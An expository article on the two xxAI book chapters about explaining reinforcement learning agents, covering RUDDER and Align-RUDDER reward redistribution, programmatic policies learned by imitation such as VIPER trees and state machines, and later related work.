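# The xxAI chapters on explaining reinforcement learning agents

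## What are the two chapters, and why are reinforcement learning agents hard to explain?

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Most of its early work dealt with image classifiers. For example, after a neural network labels a photograph "cow", a second method colours in the pixels that most influenced the label, producing a heatmap or saliency map. *xxAI - Beyond Explainable AI* (2022) is an open-access book about where explanation might go from there. Its editors are Andreas Holzinger, Randy Goebel, Ruth Fong, Taesup Moon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek, and Springer published it as volume 13200 of Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence. Two of its 17 chapters deal with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

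The book grew out of a workshop on 18 July 2020, attached to ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. The organisers set out three aims in the workshop's announcement, ICML's *XXAI*. The first was to explain models other than neural network classifiers, such as reinforcement learning agents. The second was to develop explanations in forms other than heatmaps, such as dialogue systems that answer a user's questions. The third was to go beyond explaining models to improving them and verifying that they behave as they should.

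Both chapters on agents fit all three aims. *XAI and Strategy Extraction via Reward Redistribution* has eight authors, six of them at Johannes Kepler University Linz: Marius-Constantin Dinu, Markus Hofmarcher, Vihang Patil, Matthias Dorfer, Patrick Blies, Johannes Brandstetter, Jose Arjona-Medina and Sepp Hochreiter. Hochreiter had given an invited talk of the same title at the workshop. The chapter's methods, RUDDER and Align-RUDDER, move an agent's reward to the events that led to it. *Interpretable, Verifiable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning via Program Synthesis* is by Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, Jeevana Priya Inala of Microsoft Research and Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT. It also originated in an invited talk, Bastani's *Interpretable, Robust, and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It covers programmatic policies, which are short programs that replace an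 agent's neural network.

### An agent, a key and a door

Dinu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. An agent in a house has to fetch a key, carry it to a locked door and unlock it. The agent then receives the treasure behind the door, and the episode (one complete attempt) ends.

The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, including where it stands, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as taking a step or picking something up. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Bastani and colleagues treat it as a plain function from states to actions, while Dinu and colleagues let it assign probabilities to the actions. In current systems the policy is opaque because it is usually a deep neural network.

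After every action the environment supplies a new state and a reward, which is just a number. In the house the reward is 0 at every step except the last, where the treasure brings 1. This is a delayed reward: it arrives long after the actions that earned it. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Counted from step $t$ onwards, it is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

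where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Dinu and colleagues mostly work with episodes of limited length and set $\gamma = 1$, so the return is a simple sum. Training aims at a policy whose expected return from the start is as high as possible.

The Q-function gives the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

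$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\right].$$

As a made-up example, suppose a half-trained agent still wanders a good deal. When it picks up the key, it goes on to reach the treasure in half of its episodes; when it walks past the key, it comes back and succeeds in only a fifth. If the treasure is worth 1, the Q-value of picking up the key is 0.5 and that of walking past is 0.2. Both actions earn an immediate reward of 0, so the only reason to prefer picking up the key is the 0.3 difference in expected future reward.

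Credit assignment means working out which actions in an episode caused its return. An agent that reaches the treasure after 60 steps receives a single reward of 1 for 60 actions, most of them walking. Dinu and colleagues give chess as a larger example, since a player makes dozens of moves and then learns only "win", "lose" or "draw". Longer delays make credit assignment harder because a learner that estimates Q-values has to average over the possible futures, and their number grows exponentially with the delay. With two actions available at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions and more than a million of twenty.

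### What a heatmap leaves out

When the agent picks up the key, a heatmap over that one image would presumably highlight the key. This is correct but not much help, because a person watching would already have guessed that the key mattered. They would want to know what the key is for, but the door it opens may be in another room and forty steps away.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces a real example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent moves right, and the saliency map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right. The map shows which objects influenced this move, but not whether the agent is heading for a far corner or what it would do once the pills ran out. Such maps also require an agent whose state is an image, which rules out many agents. Some researchers doubt that the maps explain even image-based agents. Atrey,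 Clary and Jensen titled their 2020 analysis, which Saulières recommends on the subject, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

The deeper problem is that an agent's decisions affect later ones. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but an agent that turns left instead of right changes which states it will meet for the rest of the episode, so nobody can judge the turn alone. In discussing guarantees, Bastani and colleagues argue that trusting an agent after deployment requires reasoning about "sequences of highly connected decisions" rather than isolated predictions. Hochreiter argues that people understand a strategy best when each action is evaluated immediately and has no hidden consequences later. The key-and-door agent is especially hard to understand by this standard because every consequence that matters is hidden until the end.

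Sequences also make it harder to trace a decision back to the agent's training. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives, points out that a classifier's output can often be traced to individual training examples, whereas an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences. Researchers therefore tend to work with trajectories, the records of states and actions over an episode. Even a trajectory may be too small a unit. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods can explain an action, a trajectory or an entire policy, but that the field had no formal definition of a behaviour, meaning a pattern of actions across many episodes. They propose to define a behaviour as any function that gives each policy a number. For the agent in the house, that could be the share of episodes in which it tries the door before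 it has the key.

### Kinds of explanation

The chapters rely on the wider field's distinction between local and global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the agent stepped left at a given moment, and heatmaps are of this kind. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Both chapters focus mainly on global explanations, though each method can also help explain a single step.

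Explanations can also be built into a model or added after training. Some models are readable by design, such as a small decision tree, a chain of if-then questions that ends in an answer. Post-hoc methods leave the trained model unchanged and add an explanation afterwards, often with the help of a second model. Dinu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which readable models provide more detailed explanations but often perform worse, while post-hoc methods reduce performance little or not at all but reveal less about the model's inner workings.

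Bastani's programs don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. They are designed to be readable, but they are usually produced by imitating a trained neural network. If the program then chooses the agent's actions, the program is the policy and needs no separate explanation. If the network still chooses the actions and the program is used only to explain them, the explanation is only as good as the imitation.

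The distinction between sensitivity analysis and contribution analysis matters most for the Linz group. Both take a model $f$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and give each input a score. Sensitivity analysis uses the derivative,

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which tells how much the output would change if the input changed a little. Contribution analysis asks how much the input added to the output that actually came out. A simple version multiplies the derivative by the input itself:

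$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sensitivities and contributions can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a model predicts the final score in a game as $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ counts gems and $x_2$ counts coins. If the player holds 1 gem and 20 coins, the prediction is 13. The derivatives are 3 for gems and 0.5 for coins, so sensitivity analysis ranks gems first, which is the right ranking for deciding what to pick up next. But the contributions are $1 \times 3 = 3$ for gems and $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ for coins, so most of the 13 points come from coins.

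Someone looking back over a finished episode has the second kind of question, because they already know the return and want to find out what produced it. This is why Hochreiter equates the two problems in the slides for the talk, writing "Contribution Analysis = Credit Assignment". A tool that XAI researchers built to explain a model's prediction can then identify which of an agent's actions contributed to the return, and the same scores can be used both to train the agent and to explain it.

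Dinu and colleagues add that sensitivity analysis can miss important inputs, because a small change to an input may have no effect even when removing it would change everything. They say contribution analysis does not have this drawback, which is true of the better contribution methods but not of the formula above. For example, if $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 5$, setting the input to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, so the input is responsible for all of the output. But the function is flat at 5, so its derivative there is 0 and the formula gives $5 \times 0 = 0$. Integrated gradients, one of the methods the chapter names, avoids this problem by averaging the derivative along the path from 0 to 5. The derivative is 1 over the first fifth of the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the method gives the correct contribution, $5 \times 0.2 = 1$.

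### Where the two approaches stand among current methods

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorted them by what they explain. The survey includes 176 works that explain an agent's policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of interactions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where explanations cover either one decision or the whole model, with no sequence in between.

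Of the 176 policy-level works, 88 give the policy a readable form, most commonly a decision tree. This group includes programmatic policies, and the survey cites the chapter by Bastani, Inala and Solar-Lezama for a detailed overview of them. The chapter by Dinu and colleagues is in a group of eight works that summarise a policy through its "critical states", the moments with a significant impact on the agent's behaviour. That placement is debatable, because reward redistribution also scores the steps of one particular episode by what they added to its return. The survey's sparse sequence-level category includes a similar method, EDGE, which predicts an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that mattered most.

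Despite the large number of policy-level works, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) calls the global explanation of policies a less mature area, and the survey's details support this. The survey reports that at least 30 of the 176 works mainly aimed at faster learning or better generalisation and happened to produce something readable. Of the 238 papers that fall clearly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 tested their explanations in a user study. The number that compared their explanations with those of a rival method was also 55.

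The two chapters address the same opacity but produce different things, as the example of the house with the key shows. Reward redistribution would yield a sequence of sub-goals, first getting the key and then unlocking the door, with a share of the treasure's value credited to each. A programmatic policy would be a rule for acting: move towards the key if the agent doesn't have it, move towards the door if it does, and unlock the door on reaching it. Someone who has only the sub-goals knows what the agent was working towards, but can't tell what it will do if it drops the key halfway. They could tell from the rule, because it covers every state the agent can be in, but the rule doesn't identify picking up the key as the step that raised the chance of treasure from 0.2 to 0.5.

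## How does reward redistribution reveal an agent's strategy?

Reward redistribution assigns the reward an agent receives at the end of an episode to the earlier steps that made success more likely. Dinu and colleagues define a strategy as a sequence of events that leads to a desirable outcome, so the steps that receive large rewards, in order, are a candidate for the agent's strategy. The Linz group finds those steps in two ways. RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", uses a neural network, while its successor, Align-RUDDER, uses a technique biologists developed for comparing proteins.

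### Paying for changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a second network alongside the agent's policy. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After every step, the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode from the part it has seen so far. If $g$ is this prediction and $(s,a)_{0:t}$ stands for the states and actions up to step $t$, the new reward is

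$$R_{t+1} = g\big((s,a)_{0:t}\big) - g\big((s,a)_{0:t-1}\big).$$

In the house with the key, suppose the LSTM predicts 0.2 while the agent has no key, 0.5 once it has the key and 1 when the door opens. The first step gets a reward of 0.2 because no prediction came before it. Picking up the key gets 0.3, opening the door gets 0.5, and all the walking in between gets 0, so the total is still 1. If the agent instead picks up the key and drops it down a well, the prediction falls to 0 and dropping the key gets -0.5. The total is then 0, the correct return for a failed episode, but picking up the key still gets 0.3.

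The predicted return changes in jumps because the task consists of sub-tasks. Most actions within a sub-task barely change the chance of success, so a graph of the Q-function over an episode is mostly flat, with a jump wherever the agent completes a sub-task. An LSTM suits this pattern because it can keep its memory, and so its prediction, unchanged until something relevant happens. A network without memory would have to predict the return from scratch at every time step, and each small error would become a spurious reward.

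However, steps in the expected return appear only where success is uncertain. If an agent always reaches the treasure, its expected return is 1 from the first move, so picking up the key doesn't raise it and receives no reward, even though the agent can't open the door without the key. The LSTM's training data therefore has to include failures as well as successes.

Redistributing the reward does not change which policy is best, however badly the LSTM predicts, because the new task is return-equivalent to the original. This means that the two tasks differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. RUDDER ensures this by keeping the total reward of each episode fixed. The redistributed rewards add up to the LSTM's last prediction, and an extra reward at the end makes up any difference between that prediction and the actual return.

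This guarantee is useful for training but does not ensure a good explanation. Spreading the return evenly over all steps would also satisfy it, but nobody could read a strategy from the result. One later method, IRCR, does this, according to the overview in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

An informative redistribution has to come close to what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call an optimal one. A redistribution is optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of all future rewards is zero. They prove that this happens exactly when the expected payment, given the states and actions at steps $t-1$ and $t$, equals the change in the original Q-value. With $Q^{\pi}_t$ as shorthand for the Q-value at step $t$, the condition is

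$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}] = Q^{\pi}_t - Q^{\pi}_{t-1}.$$

This is because a Q-value already averages over everything that may follow, so later deviations from that average cancel out. For example, an agent with the key gains 0.5 at the door half of the time and loses 0.5 somewhere on the way the other half. The learner can therefore rank the actions in a state by their average immediate reward, without looking ahead. A human reader can also see each action's expected consequences immediately, which is the condition Hochreiter set for a strategy people can understand.

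A trained LSTM only approximates this. On 52 Atari video games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm. The combination learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and more slowly in 20. In the game Bowling, where they gave the reward only at the end, RUDDER moved it to the moments when the player steers the ball into the pins. But they warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution may introduce spurious rewards. More experience can correct a spurious reward during training, but an explanation based on one would be wrong about what mattered.

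### Aligning demonstrations

An LSTM needs many episodes to learn from, and good ones are scarce in hard tasks because an exploring agent may take far too long to find its first success and human demonstrations are tedious to produce. Expert demonstrations also all have high returns, so the LSTM needs random episodes with very low returns as a contrast, and it generalises poorly from the two extremes. For these reasons, *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) replaced the LSTM with a profile model, a table that scores how well a new sequence of events follows the common pattern of the demonstrations. Dinu and colleagues add that an LSTM also makes the strategy harder to explain. Its prediction often changes only a little from one event to the next, so its sub-tasks are hard to pick out, and a reader would have to inspect many episodes to find the common ones.

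The idea comes from bioinformatics. Related proteins in different species share the regions that matter for their function, and writing the sequences under one another, with gaps where needed, makes those regions visible. Successful demonstrations of the same task should likewise share the events that matter. The method has five steps:

1. Define events. An algorithm groups similar changes of state into clusters, and each cluster is an event, such as gaining a log in Minecraft. Each demonstration becomes a string of events, without the actions.
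2. Set the scores. Matching an event with itself scores $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations. Matching two different events scores a constant, typically a small negative number. An event that makes up half of the demonstrations scores 2 and one that makes up 1% scores 100, so the alignment favours lining up rare events.
3. Align the demonstrations. ClustalW, a program for aligning biological sequences, inserts gaps so as to make the total score over all pairs of demonstrations as high as possible.
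4. Build the profile model. It has a column for each position in the alignment and gives an event a high score at the positions where it is common.
5. Redistribute the reward. After each new event, the method aligns the episode so far with the profile and pays the agent in proportion to the change in score.

If $S(\tau_t)$ is the score of the events up to step $t$, the payment is

$$R_{t+1} = C\,\big(S(\tau_t) - S(\tau_{t-1})\big),$$

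where $C$ is the average return of the demonstrations divided by their average total score. As in RUDDER, a final correction brings the sum of the payments to the episode's actual return.

As an invented example, suppose the profile gives 2 points for the key, 3 for the door and 5 for the treasure, while gaps and all other events score 0. A complete demonstration scores 10. If the demonstrations return 20, then $C = 20/10 = 2$, and two new episodes receive these payments:

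| Episode | Key | Wander | Door | Treasure | Correction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the treasure | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Stops at the door | 4 | 0 | 6 | none | −10 | 0 |

The second row shows how far the agent followed the strategy. The −10 correction shows that the agent then failed, but not why, because it comes at the end and isn't tied to a particular action. It is also a delayed reward, which the method was meant to remove. The correction averages zero over the demonstrations, but a new agent that often stops at the door will keep receiving it.

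The size of a reward also means something different in Align-RUDDER than in RUDDER. RUDDER's reward of 0.3 for the key estimates how much the key raised the expected return. Align-RUDDER's reward of 4 reflects how rare the event is and how consistently it appears at that point in the demonstrations. If every demonstrator had fed the cat before fetching the key, feeding the cat would earn a reward too. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment may pick events that are not essential for reaching the goal, but point out that the optimal policies stay the same, which is more reassuring for training an agent than for understanding one.

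### Rooms, portals and diamonds

Patil and colleagues first compared alignment with an LSTM on a task where they knew the right answer. An agent moves along a line, collects a key and then opens a chest. A method counts as detecting either event if it assigns that event more reward than the average for the episode. The team trained on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and tested on 1,000 others. Averaged over the three training sizes, alignment detected 96% of these events and the LSTM 46%. This is the most direct test of the explanation itself, because the larger experiments measure how well agents learn.

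The next two tasks take place on grids: FourRooms, with 12 × 12 cells, and EightRooms, with 12 × 24. In both, the agent must get from the first room to a target in the last within 200 steps. The only way out of the first room is a portal whose entrance moves between episodes, so copying the demonstrations is not enough. Over 100 trials, the team counted the episodes each method needed to reach 80% of the demonstrations' average return. They compared Align-RUDDER with RUDDER using its LSTM, two methods designed to learn from demonstrations (SQIL and DQfD), and behavioural cloning (directly imitating the demonstrator's actions) followed by Q-learning. With ten or fewer demonstrations, Align-RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than all of them, with p-values below $10^{-10}$ in FourRooms and $10^{-19}$ in EightRooms. Dinu and colleagues identified three kinds of sub-task from the redistributed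 reward: entering the portal, crossing a room from entrance to exit, and reaching the target.

Minecraft is much harder. The environment rewarded only the diamond, and to mine one a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig for stone, make a better pickaxe, smelt iron and so on, in a landscape that differs in every episode. The MineRL dataset has 117 human demonstrations of the task, 67 of which end with a diamond. Patil and colleagues aligned the ten shortest of those 67. Clustering gave 19 events, all of them changes in the player's inventory, and the alignment gave 31 sub-tasks. A separate sub-agent learned each sub-task, first by imitation and then by trial and error, while a main agent decided which sub-agent to run.

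The agent mined a diamond in 0.1% of episodes. Because the sub-tasks come one after another, this corresponds to an average success rate of about 80% per sub-task. At 50% per sub-task, the agent would find a diamond about once in two billion attempts. The alignment also helps to show where the agent falls behind. Patil and colleagues compared how often the agent and the human players complete each event in the common sequence, and found that the agent does worst at the later sub-tasks. Fewer demonstrations get that far, and the agent can practise a late sub-task only after completing all the earlier ones.

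The common sequence leaves out dirt, which players pick up by accident while digging. More surprisingly, it also leaves out torches. Most of the experts dug in near-complete darkness without making any, which an observer could miss in hours of video. However, the ten demonstrations were the fastest ones, and making torches takes time, so the finding may apply only to players in a hurry. An event's absence from the common sequence shows that most of these players did without it, but not that it is useless.

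Both Linz papers describe Align-RUDDER as, to their knowledge, the first pure learning method to mine a diamond. The word "pure" matters because an earlier system, ForgER++, had mined one in 0.0667% of episodes, but with sub-goals from a hand-made rule and no limit on training steps. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) later presented DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds without any human demonstrations or curriculum, and all ten training runs found them within 100 million steps. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from recorded human play and obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions.

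Align-RUDDER is out of date as a way of getting diamonds, but its list of sub-tasks is harder to replace. DreamerV3's strategy is inside its neural networks, and Dreamer 4 follows a fixed sequence of sub-tasks that its developers supplied. Because alignment needs only recorded episodes, someone could in principle use it to find what DreamerV3's successful runs have in common.

### How much the alignment explains

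A reader can understand the strategy only if they can name the events in it. In Minecraft they can, because each cluster matched an item. It is less clear what the clusters would be for a walking robot, whose state changes slightly all the time. The number of events also has to stay small, at around 20, because with many more, a good alignment no longer stands out from a random one. Merging clusters reduces the number, but may combine events that a reader would need to tell apart.

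The demonstrations must also share a strategy. If one expert goes through the door and another climbs in through the window, the two strings may have little in common. Dinu and colleagues suggest including at least two demonstrations of each strategy. If alignment fails altogether, the reward stays at the end of the episode and the optimal policies don't change, but the method provides no explanation.

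Even a good alignment describes an agent's behaviour, not its network's computation. The first step discards the actions, so the alignment records the order of events without the choices that caused them. The Minecraft agent is a special case because its main agent starts out running the sub-agents in the order of the alignment. The strategy therefore describes that agent partly by design, although the main agent may deviate from it, and a neural network still picks every action within a sub-task such as "get iron ore". For any other agent, the alignment summarises the recorded episodes, so the explanation omits situations that didn't occur in them.

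Dinu and colleagues describe the extracted sub-tasks as often easy to interpret. They base this on their own inspection and report no user study, so nobody has measured whether other people can use such a strategy to predict what an agent will do.

### Reward redistribution since the chapter

Most later work on reward redistribution has aimed at faster learning. Lin and colleagues sort earlier methods into two families. The first, which includes RUDDER, predicts the return of the whole episode well but, they argue, gives too little weight to how that return is divided among the steps. The second directly learns step rewards that add up to the return but ignores the order of events. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at an arbitrary point and learns a reward for each part, so that the two rewards add up to the return. The reward for a single step is the difference between the rewards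 of two partial episodes, one a step longer than the other, much as in RUDDER. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) models how the rewards of different steps depend on each other, and again the reported gains are in sample efficiency and performance.

Where these papers discuss interpretability, their claims are cautious. TAR2, the method in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), divides a team's reward over both time steps and team members. Plotting the shares can hint at an agent's role or at turning points in a game. But the paper claims only "partial interpretability" for the method, says the shares are hard to read directly in complex games such as simulated football, and leaves a systematic study to future work.

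*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) reverses the order of RUDDER by starting with a graph of explanations and using it to decide where in the episode a reward belongs. Ordinary discounting, by contrast, gives more credit to actions close to the reward, whether or not they had anything to do with it. If an event that explains the reward has its own explanation, the graph-based method moves part of the reward further back. As in RUDDER, the total reward stays the same. The redistributed rewards can be no more reliable than the explanations in the graph.

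Hochreiter's group has meanwhile taken RUDDER's idea to language models. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and training usually rewards only the answer, which is the delayed-reward problem again. GRPO, the most popular training method, spreads the credit evenly over the whole text. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, cut the text into segments and give each a share of the credit. They need no LSTM, because the language model itself can estimate how likely the correct answer is at any point. If $x$ is the question, $u_{1:t}$ the text up to segment $t$, $y^*$ the correct answer and $u^*$ a reference solution, the share of segment $t$ is proportional to

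$$\big[p(y^* \mid x, u_{1:t}) - p(y^* \mid x, u_{1:t-1})\big] + \big[p(u^* \mid x, u_{1:t}) - p(u^* \mid x, u_{1:t-1})\big].$$

A segment earns credit by making the correct answer, or the path to it, more probable. This training beat GRPO on four of five mathematics tests with a 4-billion-parameter model. On the AIME, a competition for American school students, the score rose from 0.850 to 0.908 on the 2024 edition but fell from 0.600 to 0.583 on the 2025 edition. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing.

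The comparison with attribution methods matters more for explanation. Ielanskyi and colleagues scored the same chains of thought in several ways. Two standard attribution methods, one based on gradients and one that leaves out a segment and measures the effect, agreed closely with each other. RREDCoT's scores agreed best with a slow but direct check, which measures how often the model succeeds when it completes its answer many times from each point. The team concludes that attribution shows what contributed to the text the model wrote, while credit assignment shows what contributed to the reward.

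Hochreiter's slides include the slogan "Contribution Analysis = Credit Assignment". This holds for RUDDER because its model predicts the return, so contributions to the model's output are contributions to the predicted return. It doesn't always hold for a language model, whose output is text, because a segment can strongly affect the text without bringing the model closer to a correct answer.

Ielanskyi and colleagues offer RREDCoT as an analysis tool as well as a training method. It could identify the sentence that made a correct solution likely, or the one that led the model into error. But the scores depend on the model's own probabilities being reasonably accurate, and they require an informative reference solution. The method therefore can't measure progress on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

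## How can an agent's policy be turned into a program that people can read?

In their chapter, Bastani and colleagues describe several kinds of programmatic policy for different tasks. A person can read such a program one condition at a time, but can't interpret any single one of the thousands or millions of numbers in a neural network.

### Kinds of program

The simplest kind of readable program is a decision tree. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. A tree for this task might test whether the pole's angle is above some threshold, then output "left" or "right". *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) found that a tree with a single test was enough for a perfect score. But trees test a fixed set of numbers, so they are hard to use when the input is a list of other agents or a history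 of observations.

A state machine policy adds memory. It has a few modes, each with a simple action rule and conditions for switching to another mode. The chapter's main example comes from Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*. A car stands between two parked cars and has to reach the next lane without hitting either. The whole policy fits in a small table:

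| Mode | Velocity | Steering | When to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 (forward) | 0.35 (left) | To mode 2 when the gap in front is at most 0.31; to mode 3 when the sideways position $x$ is at most −1.13 |
| 2 | −2.0 (backward) | −0.09 (slightly right) | To mode 1 when the gap behind is at most 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.6 (forward) | −0.35 (right) | Stop when the heading is at most 1.58 radians |

The car starts in mode 1 and drives forward and to the left until it is close to the car in front. In mode 2 it reverses until it is close to the car behind. Steering slightly right while reversing also turns the car's nose left, so after each round it points further out of the space. Once it is far enough left to pass the car in front, mode 3 steers it right until it is parallel to the lane, at a heading of about 90 degrees. The memory helps because a car halfway between its neighbours could reasonably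 drive forward or reverse, and the mode determines which direction it takes.

List-processing programs are for tasks with many agents or objects. They combine standard operations such as "filter", which keeps the entries that pass a test, and "map", which computes a score for each entry. In *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021) used them for two groups of robots that have to cross paths. The robots can see roughly where the others are but not where they are going, so they have to ask. Each robot runs the same program, which selects two others to ask:

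- One rule selects the nearest robot within a certain range of directions. This is probably a neighbour from the same group, which the robot might bump into.
- The other rule selects a random robot at least 3.41 units away, which probably belongs to the opposite group.

The random choice spreads the work, because identical robots with a fixed rule might all question the same one. (The chapter numbers the two rules inconsistently. Its picture of them in action, which has three groups, comes from a program for a different task.)

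These rules determine which other robots a robot receives messages from, but not how it moves. To control movement, the team combined the program with a transformer, a neural network that processes a list by giving each entry an attention weight. An ordinary transformer gives every other robot at least a small weight. In the combined version, called a neurosymbolic transformer, the program sets the weights to zero for all robots except those it selects. On two formation-flying tasks, it performed about as well as a transformer with full communication, but only after the team retrained the network with the program in place. A reader can see which robots could have influenced a move, but not how the network used their messages.

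### Learning by imitation

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each number slightly in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work for most programs, because a test of the pole's angle can't be changed gradually into a test of the cart's speed, so there is no gradient to follow. Inala and colleagues tried to optimise state machines directly with numerical methods, but the results were poor even on the training tasks.

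Imitation avoids this problem. A neural network first learns the task by reinforcement learning and becomes the oracle policy. The program then only has to match the oracle's actions on a list of examples, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

However, the program may fail if its examples come only from recordings of the oracle at work, as in behavioural cloning. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If the oracle always drives in the centre of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of a car near the edge. When the program makes a small error and drifts off-centre, it has no example to learn the correction from, so it may drift further.

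DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") repairs this by collecting examples in the states that the program itself reaches:

1. Record the oracle's states and actions, and fit a first program to them.
2. Let the program act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the oracle what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the earlier examples and fit a new program to all of them.
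5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the program that performs best.

The training data now includes the off-centre car and the oracle's actions for bringing it back to the centre. Labelling these situations would be tedious for a human expert, but a neural network can label thousands of them.

### Mistakes that matter

DAgger treats all disagreements with the oracle as equally bad. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters a great deal when the ball is about to pass the paddle and hardly at all when it is far away. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced, uses the oracle's Q-function to tell these situations apart. It gives each state the weight

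$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_{a} Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the oracle chooses every action. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.

In an invented example, the paddle can move left or right. When the ball is close, the Q-values are 10 for the correct move and 0 for the wrong one, so the weight is 10. When the ball is far away, the Q-values are 10 and 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. VIPER draws a new training set from the collected examples in proportion to these weights, which makes the first state 20 times as likely to appear as the second. A standard tree-building algorithm then fits a tree to the new set. If the tree is too small to choose the correct move in every state, it will tend to choose correctly in the states where a mistake would lose the most reward.

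The justification is an inequality. If $\hat\pi$ is the program and $\pi^*$ the oracle, the loss from following the program for one step is at most the weight, and it is zero where the two agree:

$$V(s) - Q(s,\hat\pi(s)) \;\le\; w(s)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 when the program and the oracle choose different actions and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of the left side over the states the program visits equals the oracle's expected return minus the program's. The same sum of the right side is an upper bound on this difference, so making it small guarantees that the program's return is close to the oracle's. The chapter calls it a lower bound and prints the last factor as 1 when the two agree, but the original paper gives both correctly. The bound can be loose when there are more than two actions. With Q-values of 10, 9 and 0, choosing the second-best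 action lowers the expected return by 1, but the right side is 10.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama also show that counting disagreements with the oracle can favour a much worse program. They construct a corridor in which the oracle walks left and takes a side exit just before the end, for a reward of $T$. Counting favours a program that always walks left, because it disagrees with the oracle in only one state, but that program misses the exit and earns nothing. A program that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it earns a reward at the other end that is less than 1 point smaller than $T$.

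On Atari Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes (questions and final answers together), while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, the numbers were 127 and 3,459. But when Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same game in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trees of the same size performed about equally well. They suggest that their Q-values may have been poorly estimated, or that the difference comes from the kind of tree they used or how they limited its size. The argument for the weighting is sound, but the tenfold reduction in size may not hold in other set-ups.

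### When the oracle is a poor teacher

An oracle may also do things that its student can't copy. For example, a network might get out of the parking space with an irregular series of small corrections that no three-mode program could reproduce. So Inala and colleagues dropped the neural network when learning state machines and used adaptive teaching, in which the teacher adjusts to the student.

For each starting position, the teacher works out a fixed plan, such as "forward and left for this long, then backward for that long". The student, a state machine, has to merge these plans into one policy by working out which steps of different plans belong to the same mode and which conditions would trigger switches between modes at the right moments. The teacher then revises its plans to earn a high reward while staying close to what the student can do, and the student learns from them again. The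 teacher needs a model of how the car moves to plan. The method also suits only small state machines, because the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. None of the team's six tasks needed more than four modes.

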